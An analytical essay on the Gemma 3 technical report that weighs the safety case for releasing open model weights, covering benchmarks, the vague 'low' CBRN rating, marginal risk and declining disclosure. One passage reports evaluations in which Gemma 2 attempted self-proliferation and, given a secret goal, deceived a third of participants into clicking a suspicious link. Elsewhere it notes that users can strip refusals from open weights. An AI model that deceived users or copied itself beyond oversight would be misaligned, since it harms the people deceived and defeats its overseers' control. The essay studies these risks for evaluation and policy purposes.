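# The Gemma 3 Technical Report and the Safety of Open-Weight Releases

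## What is Gemma 3, and what could it do?

Gemma 3 is a family of language models that Google DeepMind released on 12 March 2025. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more of it, one fragment at a time. Google built Gemma 3 from the same research as Gemini, its commercial line, but made the models small enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single high-end graphics card, and let anyone download them. It published the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) with the models, which mostly covers architecture and benchmark scores.

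A short section near the end of the report covers safety. The Gemma Team rates the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards as low and expects the release to have a negligible effect on overall risk. This assessment matters because a company cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, even if its tests missed something.

### Open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion. Many companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. Someone using Gemini sends a question over the internet and receives an answer without getting access to the weights. Google can log the exchange, filter it, close the account, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one.

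Anyone can download, study, modify and share an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and nobody can recall it afterwards. The term is narrower than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the code used to produce them, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and Google did the same with Gemma 3. The Gemma Team reports how much text the model was trained on but did not release that text.

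*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models, taken from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Developers want downloadable weights because they bring broader access, more room for customisation and the ability to run the model locally. The other two properties are that the original developer cannot withdraw access and cannot monitor or moderate use. A developer can ship a safety filter with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such filters trivial to disable for a user who has the model. Users can also retrain the model, whether to adapt it to a hospital's records or to remove its refusals.

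Google faced the recall problem in practice in the autumn of 2025. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her, complete with links to fake news articles. On 31 October Google removed Gemma 3 from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. According to VentureBeat, Google explained that non-developers had been asking factual questions of a model never meant for consumers. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, and every downloaded copy kept working. In a second letter, published by her office as *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn wrote that developers had already exported the weights into hundreds of applications beyond Google's control. Her letter is a political document, and its charge of bias against conservatives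 is a separate matter, but she is right that Google cannot control exported copies, and it would have had no stronger remedy for a fault worse than defamation.

### How Google built it

Gemma 3 comes in four sizes, labeled 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B for their parameter counts in billions. All four process text, and the three larger ones also accept images. A separate network of about 400 million parameters turns each image into 256 vectors, which the language model processes much as it does words. The three larger models can take in 128,000 tokens at once (a token is a word or a piece of one), roughly the length of a novel, while the 1B model can take in 32,000. Google trained the 1B model on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion.

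Each size comes in a pre-trained version, which continues the text it is given, and an instruction-tuned version, which Google trained further to follow requests and to refuse some.

Google trained all the Gemma 3 models by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". In ordinary training, a model learns only from the token that actually comes next in the text. In distillation, the teacher also provides probabilities for other possible tokens. After "the patient received a", it might put a third of its probability on "dose", somewhat less on "diagnosis", and a little on hundreds of other continuations, and the student learns from all these probabilities.

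The full vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, and the Gemma Team used only a sample of them at each position:

1. The teacher reads the training text and assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in the vocabulary.
2. The training system draws a set S of 256 tokens, favouring those to which the teacher gave high probability.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, so that the target for a token in S is t(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), with the sum running over all u in S.
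4. The student produces its own probabilities q(v), and the system adjusts the student's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, L = −Σ t(v) log q(v), which grows as the student's probabilities depart from the teacher's.

The Gemma Team does not name the teacher, but it found that a small teacher gives a better student after a short training run and a large teacher gives a better one after a long run.

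Instruction tuning began with a second round of distillation, from a large instruction-tuned teacher. Reinforcement learning followed, strengthening behaviour that earned rewards. The rewards came from human ratings, from running the model's code, and from checking its mathematics answers against known solutions. Some of the training also aimed to make the model less harmful.

One change to the architecture reduces the memory Gemma 3 needs for long documents, so more people can run it. A language model's attention layers use information from earlier tokens, and they store values for each token in the KV cache. On a long document, this cache can take up about as much memory as the model itself. Gemma 3 has five "local" layers, which use only the latest 1,024 tokens, for every "global" layer, which uses all of them. In a trial on a 2-billion-parameter model with 32,000 tokens of text, the cache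 added 60 per cent to memory use when every layer was global, but less than 15 per cent with three local layers per global one and the 1,024-token window. Prediction quality barely changed, even with seven local layers per global one.

Google also published quantised versions, which store each weight with fewer bits at some cost in precision. These are the memory needs that the Gemma Team reports, in gigabytes:

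| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | 4 bits, with cache for 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 4B | 8.0 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| 12B | 24.0 | 6.6 | 21.5 |
| 27B | 54.0 | 14.1 | 32.8 |

At full precision, the 27B model and its cache take 72.7 GB and fit on one 80 GB data-centre card. At 4 bits, the weights fit on a 24 GB gaming card, with room left for a conversation of moderate length. A 32,000-token document needs a workstation card or a computer with plenty of shared memory. Hobbyists can also modify the model. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Gemma 3*, Farabet and Warkentin (2025) invited developers to train and adapt it on "even your gaming GPU".

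### Benchmark scores, then and since

Google compared the instruction-tuned 27B model with its predecessor, Gemma 2, and with Google's closed models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test. MATH consists of competition problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and random guessing would score about 25% on it. MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of academic subjects, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

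| Benchmark | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.6 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.3 | 42.4 | 59.1 | 64.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.9 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 79.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.4 | 29.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| SimpleQA | 9.2 | 10.0 | 24.9 | 44.3 |

The gains are very uneven. The mathematics score rose by 33 points, and memorised test questions probably don't explain the increase, since the score on HiddenMath, a problem set that Google keeps private, rose from 14.8 to 60.3. Factual recall hardly improved. The Gemma Team's description of the 27B model in the abstract as "comparable to Gemini-1.5-Pro across benchmarks" is fair for mathematics but generous for science, where the model trails by almost 17 points. Gemma 3 was a small model that had become good at working through problems but was still weak at recalling facts. This helps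 to explain the trouble with Senator Blackburn, and it matters for any test that measures danger by asking a model for facts.

Human raters liked Gemma 3 better than these scores would suggest. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, the 27B model had a preliminary score of 1338 on 8 March 2025, which placed it ninth. Gemma 2 27B scored 1220. Under the site's Elo rating system, which is also used in chess, a 118-point lead means that raters should prefer the newer model about two times in three. Gemma 3 also ranked above DeepSeek-V3 (1318), a Chinese open-weight model with about 25 times as many parameters, but below DeepSeek-R1 (1363), which reasons at length before it answers. Because the Arena measures which answer people prefer, a pleasant, well-organised reply can win even if it contains a factual error.

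These were strong results for early 2025, but they dated quickly. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4, whose largest model has 31 billion parameters and so needs about the same class of hardware as Gemma 3 27B. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), it scores 84.3 on GPQA Diamond, twice Gemma 3's score and almost 20 points above that of Gemini 2.0 Pro, one of Google's best closed models when Gemma 3 came out. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scores 89.2, compared with 20.8 for Gemma 3 27B. Part of the improvement comes from a "thinking mode" that Gemma 3 lacked, in which the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. By June 2026 Gemma 3 27B had fallen to 157th on the Arena, while Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd.

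The smallest models changed at least as much. Gemma 4's smallest, E2B, has 2.3 billion effective parameters (about 5 billion including lookup tables that need little computation). It roughly matches Gemma 3 27B overall, scoring 43.4 on GPQA Diamond against 42.4, though it remains behind on MMLU-Pro. Its text weights take up 0.8 GB in their most compressed form, so a level of ability that required a good graphics card in March 2025 fit on an ordinary phone thirteen months later. Google has continued to add intermediate sizes, and in June *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a version for laptops.

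### Licences and spread

Google released Gemma 3 under its own contract, the *Gemma Terms of Use*. People may use, modify and redistribute the models, commercially or otherwise, as long as they avoid the uses banned by the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* and require the same of anyone they give the models to. The banned uses include dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. The terms also cover models trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it. Google may end the agreement with anyone who breaks it, and that person must then delete every copy.

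Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It cannot remotely restrict a copy on someone's own computer, so the clause matters mainly where Google or a cooperative company hosts the model. The terms give Google grounds to sue a business or to ask a website to take down a modified version, but they will not deter someone who already intends to commit a serious crime.

Gemma 4 dropped these restrictions. Google released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits almost any use as long as copies keep the legal notices. In *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, Google said the change gives developers more autonomy and legal clarity. VentureBeat reported that Google also had a commercial motive, because the custom terms, which Google could revise at will, had been driving business customers to competitors such as Mistral and Alibaba's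 Qwen. The change probably reduces safety only slightly, since Google could enforce little through the old terms, but it means that Google's most capable open model now has the fewest conditions on its use.

Downloads have grown faster with each generation. At Gemma 3's launch, Farabet and Warkentin counted more than 100 million downloads across the Gemma family and 60,000 modified versions that other people had made and shared. By April 2026, Google reported 400 million downloads and 100,000 modified versions. Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, announced the billionth download on 20 August 2026, less than five months later. These totals are a poor measure of how many people use Gemma 3 itself, because they cover every Gemma model since 2024 and a single developer's automated systems can download the same file many times.

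## What did Google test, and what does "low" CBRN knowledge mean?

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* devotes about three pages to privacy and safety. It covers how much training text the models recite, how Google trained them to avoid harmful answers, how often they still broke Google's content rules, and how much they knew about CBRN hazards. The report gives less detail where the stakes are higher, charting the memorisation results but summing up the CBRN test in one word.

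### Memorised text and personal data

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, which can expose private details. Anyone can keep probing an open-weight model for such passages indefinitely. To measure this, the Gemma Team sampled a large amount of training text, gave each model 50 tokens of a passage, and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the real continuation. A passage counted as exactly memorised if all 50 matched, and as approximately memorised if the two versions differed by an edit distance of up to 10 per cent, or about five tokens.

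Gemma 3 memorised far less than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. The 1B model memorised least, and the three larger models memorised similar amounts. Approximate memorisation was roughly 24 times as common as exact memorisation. The Gemma Team then ran the memorised outputs through a Google Cloud tool that flags possible personal information. The tool ignores context and produces many false positives, yet it flagged nothing for any Gemma 3 model. *Gemma 2* (2024) had reported that 0.00026 per cent of memorised data contained lower-severity personal information.

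The low memorisation rate is good evidence about ordinary recitation but weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. Google has tested its Gemini models with prompts that repeat a single character many times, which can divert a model from its task and make it emit training text. The Gemma 3 Technical Report describes no such attack on Gemma 3. We also can't infer much about hazardous knowledge from low memorisation, because a model can learn a fact from many differently worded pages without memorising any of them.

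### Filtering and safety training

Google filtered the pre-training data to make harmful output less likely and to remove certain personal information. The Gemma Team calls this filtering "considerable" but does not say how much text it removed or whether that included material relevant to weapons. These details would be useful because filtering is the only one of Google's measures that affects the pre-trained models, which were not trained to refuse requests.

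Google then trained the instruction-tuned models to avoid six kinds of output:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- personal information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers
- hate speech and harassment
- dangerous or malicious content, including instructions for harmful activities
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus

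Google used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning from human ratings. Help with a weapon would presumably fall under dangerous content, though none of the six rules mentions weapons. All six govern what the model will say, and a model can learn to refuse a question but retain the knowledge needed to answer it. Because users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, testing Gemma 3's knowledge matters more than it would for a closed model.

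### Baseline assurance

Google calls its pre-release safety tests "assurance evaluations". Under the rules in *Gemini* (2023), a group outside the development team runs the tests, the developers never see the questions, and only broad findings go back into training. This makes it hard for developers to tune a model to the tests.

Google tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with a large number of machine-written adversarial requests, and human raters marked whether each answer broke the content rules. The Gemma Team describes the violation rate as "significantly low overall" but does not give the rate, the number of requests, or a breakdown by type of harm or model size. "Significantly" usually implies a comparison or a statistical test, but the team reports neither.

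Other developers publish such figures. Reflection, an AI company that released its first open-weight model in November 2026, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. About one harmful request in nine therefore gets through, and the model turns away almost one harmless request in five. These figures are unflattering, but a business can use them to decide whether to add its own filter. Without such figures for Gemma 3, a business can't tell whether the model's failure rate is one in twenty or one in ten thousand.

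The Gemma Team also gives no separate safety result for the model's new ability to read images, despite promising "robust and transparent model evaluations" of it. Google had reason to look closely, since the Gemini Team had found in early tests that adversarial images paired with matching questions could lead to answers that broke the rules.

### The CBRN test

Google tested Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge because the models had become better at science and mathematics. It used an internal set of multiple-choice questions for biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For chemistry, it used what the Gemma Team calls a "closed-ended knowledge-based approach on chemical hazards", developed by MacKnight and colleagues. Closed-ended questions have fixed correct answers, so a computer can mark them.

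Outsiders cannot examine the chemistry method directly, because the Gemma Team cites it only as "Macknight, Aung, and Gomes. Personal Communication". The Gemini Team graded *Gemini* models on more than 360 closed-ended questions about the hazards of different chemicals, without human raters. This is probably the same test, though the Gemini Team does not name its developers. If so, it mainly measures whether a model knows what makes a substance dangerous. Ordinary safety data sheets contain much of that information, and an attacker has harder problems to solve than finding it.

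The Gemma Team reports only that the evaluation "suggests that the knowledge of Gemma 3 models in these domains is low". It gives no score, number of questions or pass mark. It also doesn't compare Gemma 3 with any other model, so the common paraphrase "low relative to frontier models" misstates the finding. The paraphrase may well be true, given how far Gemma 3 trailed Google's closed models on general science questions, but it is a guess because nobody outside Google has seen the test scores.

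A little arithmetic shows how much room the word leaves. Suppose that each question has four options, and that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4.

A model that knows nothing scores 25 per cent by guessing, and one that knows 40 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest scores 55 per cent. Google could reasonably call either score low, or even a score of 70 per cent if experts scored 95. But these models could pose very different risks, and their weights can't be recalled once they are released.

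The rating "low" is also too coarse to show change. *Gemma 2* described the same two-part test in almost the same sentences and also rated CBRN knowledge as low. Between the two releases, the 27B model's score on GPQA Diamond rose by eight points. Hazardous knowledge may have stayed flat while general science knowledge improved, or it may have risen within the range that Google calls low.

### What failing a knowledge test shows

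When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it explained that it uses multiple-choice questions because they cover information that is necessary but not sufficient for severe harm. A model that fails is therefore less likely to be able to help cause a catastrophe, but one that passes may still lack other abilities an attacker would need. By this reasoning, a low score, which Google reports for Gemma 3, is more informative than a high one.

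The argument works for a model that answers from memory, but an attacker can get the information elsewhere and give it to the model. The larger Gemma 3 models can take in a stack of scientific papers at once, and they handle supplied text much better than they recall facts, so a closed-book quiz tests their weaker ability. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, the 27B model scored less than a quarter as high as Gemini 2.0 Pro. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answer stays faithful to a supplied document, it scored 74.9 to Gemini 2.0 Pro's 82.8.

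How much this matters depends on the user. A complete beginner might gain little, because finding the right papers and judging which ones to trust is a good part of the work. Someone with some scientific training could gain more, but the test does not measure how much.

A multiple-choice test also doesn't show whether a model can plan a project, work out why a step failed, or explain a procedure to a beginner. Google has used open-ended questions to test other models. For the first Gemini models, it wrote 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and had experts judge how accurate the answers were and how far a non-expert could act on them. It used open-ended questions again for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the answers were detailed and sometimes potentially actionable but did not consistently get a user past the key bottlenecks. The Gemma 3 Technical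 Report includes only a multiple-choice evaluation. It justifies the smaller set of tests with the rule of thumb that thorough tests of a stronger model often cover weaker ones.

The Gemma Team also describes no CBRN test in which the model could search the web or use other software, although any user can connect it to both. The team tested the instruction-tuned models as Google trained them, so the CBRN result does not cover versions that users can create by training them further on specialist texts.

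### What other developers print

Amazon gave much more detail about Nova Premier, a closed model released the same spring. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of four-option questions whose makers removed the most sensitive material before publishing it. Nova Premier scored 0.84 on the 1,273 biology questions and 0.66 on the 408 chemistry questions. Under the guessing formula above, these scores correspond to knowing about 79 per cent of the biology answers and 55 per cent of the chemistry answers.

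The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) contains scores on the same questions for four open-weight models, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP chemistry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 |

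It also gives refusal rates, which matter because a model that refuses a question can appear not to know the answer. Gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6 per cent of the biology questions and 1.7 per cent of the chemistry questions, and the other three models refused none. Refusals probably did not distort Google's result much either, but the Gemma 3 Technical Report does not mention them.

Benchmark scores for Gemma 3 would make "low" meaningful. Searches of the research literature found no independent score for it on WMDP or on the Virology Capabilities Test, a harder benchmark on laboratory virology. The WMDP questions and Gemma 3's weights are both public, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run that test.

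Amazon also tested more than recall. On ProtocolQA, where a model has to fix an error planted in a laboratory procedure, Nova Premier scored 0.48, up from 0.34 for its predecessor. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then selected 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each reply. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's danger threshold for biological weapons, and Amazon declared it safe to release. Readers may well find that verdict hard to reconcile with the 44 answers, and they can raise the objection because Krishna and colleagues published the number.

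### From knowledge to the laboratory

High scores are also hard to interpret. The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using language models. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Half the participants could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

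Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, and more of its members than of the other group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

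The researchers had picked these models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, but that performance did not carry over to lab work. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A high WMDP score is therefore poor evidence that a model would enable a novice to make a weapon.

The trial is mildly reassuring about Gemma 3. If the best models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage, Gemma 3, a weaker model released that March, probably gave them none either. But so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. It also did not include trained biologists, and models have improved a great deal since.

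How much a model's knowledge helps an attacker also varies by type of weapon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts with some relevant coursework draft attack plans with or without an AI model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had been drafted with the model. The model sometimes gave expert-level instruction in all four CBRN domains, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the plans only in the radiological domain. Google uses a single "low" to describe all four domains, though they may have little in common.

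### Less disclosure with each generation

Weak reporting is common in the industry. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's model report met a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Google's case is odder because it used to publish more about Gemma. The table compares the safety results in the Gemma Team's technical reports on Gemma 2, 3 and 4.

| Area | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
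|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of content rules | "Significantly lower", no rate | "Significantly low", no rate | "Minimal", no rate |
| CBRN knowledge | "Low", no score | "Low", no score | No result |
| Offensive hacking | Scores | No result | No result |
| Finding flaws in code | Scores | No result | No result |
| Self-proliferation | Scores | No result | No result |
| Persuasion and deception | Scores | No result | No result |

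*Gemma 2* reported results of a kind that the Gemma 3 report leaves out. The 27B model solved 34 of 76 easy hacking challenges, 1 of 13 harder ones in Google's own set, and none of 13 from the Hack the Box platform. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62, 4 and none. On self-proliferation, the ability of an AI agent to copy itself to other machines and pay for its own computing, Gemma 2 completed none of 10 challenges, though it reached 22 of 45 intermediate milestones. In a deception test, where the model posed as a learning assistant with a secret goal, it persuaded 34 per cent of participants to click a suspicious link. Readers could compare these results with those of other models, including the next Gemma. Gemma 3 was better at programming than Gemma 2, so the missing hacking scores are the most regrettable omission. The Gemma Team refers to a "streamlined set of evaluations" and does not say whether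 Google ran the older tests.

Gemma 4 continued the trend. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that the models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models" and reports major improvements in every category of content safety, but it gives no CBRN result, not even a word like "low". Google DeepMind's model card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, repeats the claim about safety evaluations and has no CBRN result either.

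Google tested Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge because the model had become better at science. Gemma 4's largest model doubled Gemma 3's score on GPQA Diamond, so by Google's own reasoning, Gemma 4 needed the test more. If Gemma 4 went through the same evaluations as Gemini, Google has multiple-choice scores and expert judgements for it but left them out of both documents.

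## Does Google's case for releasing the weights hold up?

Google was probably right that releasing Gemma 3 would add little to the risk of a catastrophe. But its argument is weaker than its conclusion, and it would be unsafe to reuse for a more capable model. The Gemma Team makes the case in a few paragraphs of the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, which come down to four premises:

1. Openness spreads the benefits of AI across society.
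2. Google had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma.
3. Larger, powerful open models already existed, so the release would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape".
4. Google shares weights only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks.

The fourth premise is a decision rule that needs some estimate of benefits and risks, and the Gemma Team supports it only with the other three premises. Google ran so few tests on Gemma 3 itself because of a separate argument, that tests of a stronger model can cover a weaker one.

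### The benefits

The Gemma Team's one concrete example of a benefit is ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter model that labels images as dangerous, sexually explicit or violent. A small website could use it to moderate images. But Google made ShieldGemma 2 itself and could have released it without the rest of Gemma 3.

A better example is C2S-Scale, a Gemma model that Google and Yale University trained further on gene activity in single cells and announced in October 2025. It predicted that a drug called silmitasertib would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system when a little interferon, an immune signalling protein, was present. Laboratory tests on human cells supported the prediction, which gives cancer researchers a lead but is still far from a treatment.

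Safety research needs weights more directly. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model by reading and altering its activations, which companies rarely expose in closed models. Google's Gemma Scope, a set of tools for this work, covered Gemma 2 at first and Gemma 3 from December 2025. People outside Google can use it because they can run the models themselves.

However, Google counts these benefits differently from the risks. It discounts the risk of Gemma 3 because people could already use other open models, but many of the people who benefit could have used other open models too. A fair comparison would set the added benefit against the added risk. Gemma 3's clearest added benefit is that it is unusually capable for a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. This is also the best reason to doubt that larger models had already created all of its risk.

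### No reports of misuse

Google can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so the absence of reports tells us little. Suppose that misusers cause n incidents and that each has an independent chance r of coming to Google's attention. The probability that Google hears of none is

P(no reports) = (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r, the chance that Google learns of any one incident, is 1 per cent, Google would miss all of 50 incidents about 60 per cent of the time. If Google could log and review use, as with a hosted model, and r were 20 per cent, the chance of missing all 50 would be about 1 in 70,000. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why hearing of no incidents would be strong evidence that few had occurred with a hosted model, and weak evidence of the same for Gemma.

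The Gemma Team promises to investigate any reports, work with academics and developers, and do its own monitoring, but it doesn't explain how it would monitor a model on someone else's computer. The same passage cites work by Lin and colleagues on real-world malicious services built on language models, so the team had reason to expect misuse of such models in general.

Google could withdraw Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Blackburn's complaint because it hosted the model there. AI Studio users had to attest that they were developers, according to Google's statement of 1 November 2025, quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*. Google learned that non-developers were using the site too. It had no similar way to learn who was using downloaded copies, or to stop them.

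### Were larger open models already as dangerous?

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. This premise relies on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models, the internet and other tools. Marginal risk is sensible to measure, because withholding one more model achieves little if a would-be attacker can get equally good help elsewhere.

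Larger open models existed in March 2025. The table shows those the Gemma Team lists from Chatbot Arena. The memory figures for the other models are estimates based on half a byte per parameter.

| Model | Arena score | Parameters (billions) | Weights at 4 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1363 | 671 | about 336 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1338 | 27 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1318 | 671 | about 336 |
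| Llama 3.1 405B | 1269 | 405 | about 203 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1257 | 70 | about 35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1257 | 72 | about 36 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 ranked above Gemma 3. Elsewhere in the report, the Gemma Team presents this as an achievement and points out that Gemma 3 outscored "much larger models". This makes it awkward for the team to cite the size of those models as a reason the release hardly matters.

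Arena votes don't measure how dangerous a model is, though, and the premise looks stronger on factual knowledge. Within the Gemma 3 family, scores on the SimpleQA factual test rise with size, from 2.2 for the 1B model to 4.0 for the 4B, 6.3 for the 12B and 10.0 for the 27B. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, which are 15 and 25 times as large as the 27B, would probably also have answered more questions about dangerous materials correctly. Google could have checked by giving them the CBRN questions that it gave Gemma 3, but the Gemma Team reports no such comparison.

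A model's size also affects who can use it and how privately. Few people own a machine that can hold DeepSeek-R1, while many own one that can hold Gemma 3. Anyone can rent access to the larger models cheaply from a cloud host, but the host can keep logs, block requests and close accounts, and it may have to answer to the police. Someone who runs Gemma 3 at home leaves no logs with a host.

Google could have made a better argument by pointing to QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model of about the same size as Gemma 3 27B, which Alibaba had released a week earlier. Anyone who wanted to run a capable model privately on a gaming graphics card could already do so, so Gemma 3 probably added little risk.

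### Many negligible steps

Marginal risk has a further problem that would remain even with perfect measurements. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose that every new open model raises the risk of some harm by a fraction d over the level that existed just before. After n releases, the risk is

Rₙ = R₀(1 + d)ⁿ.

If d is 5 per cent, each developer could fairly call its own increase in risk small. After 20 releases, though, the risk would be 2.65 times the original level.

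If Google had held Gemma 3 back, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have kept publishing, so each company could truthfully say that its own release changes little, even if the releases together change a lot. But when developers justify releases this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone else, because the others compare their models with its model.

The baseline set by existing open models rises quickly. On GPQA Diamond, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B beat Gemini 2.0 Pro, a closed Google model released fourteen months earlier, by almost 20 points. One benchmark from one company can't show how far open models lag behind closed ones across the field, but it is enough to show the difficulty with a moving baseline. A developer that promised in March 2025 to add nothing beyond what existing open models offered could have kept that promise in April 2026 while releasing a model far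 stronger than Gemma 3.

Developers could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before chatbots existed. Google uses such a baseline in one part of its safety rules, but partly undoes this in its rules on open weights.

### Relying on tests of a stronger model

Google's rule of thumb, that thorough tests of a stronger model often cover weaker ones, has a simple logic. Write c(M) for model M's capability in some hazardous domain and T for the level at which it becomes dangerous. If

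c(weaker) ≤ c(stronger) < T,

then the weaker model is below the danger level too, and testing it again would waste time. The inequality must hold separately in every domain, because a model that is worse overall can still be better at one dangerous thing. Gemma 3 27B, for example, trails Gemini 1.5 Pro in science but beats it on HiddenMath by 60.3 to 52.0.

The tests must also measure what the stronger model can do without its safeguards. If it passes only because it refuses requests or a filter catches its answers, the result doesn't apply to a model whose users can remove those safeguards. And c(weaker) must include what users can add through further training. A small open model that a specialist has trained on data from a narrow field might outperform a larger closed one in that field.

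The Gemma Team doesn't identify the stronger model it relied on. Gemini 2.0 Pro is the natural candidate, since it beat Gemma 3 27B on all ten benchmarks where the team compares them. But Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released only as an experimental model. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out later in March 2025, and on 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that Google still hadn't published its model card. Google may well have had the relevant results, but nobody outside the company could check them when Gemma 3 came out.

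Later evidence is more favorable to Google. According to the AI Agent Index, an academic database of AI agents, Google judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below its critical level for CBRN. Gemma 3 is a much weaker model, so it was very likely below that level too.

### When the stronger model nears the threshold

The rule only works while Google's best models stay below the danger level. If a stronger model exceeds that level, being weaker than it no longer shows that a model is safe, so Google has to test the weaker model directly.

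Google sets its danger levels in the Frontier Safety Framework. Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, was in force when Google released Gemma 3. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025, and Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as the most recent. The central thresholds in version 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm "at severe scale". Google also sets two kinds of earlier marker: tracked capability levels, which cover significant but less than severe harm, and alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may soon reach a critical level.

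Google's models have been getting closer to these levels. Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) both reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to the passage of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that ConductAtlas reproduces. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) model card, from August 2026, reports that the model, part of the cheaper Flash line, reached the alert thresholds for both cyber and CBRN but no tracked or critical level.

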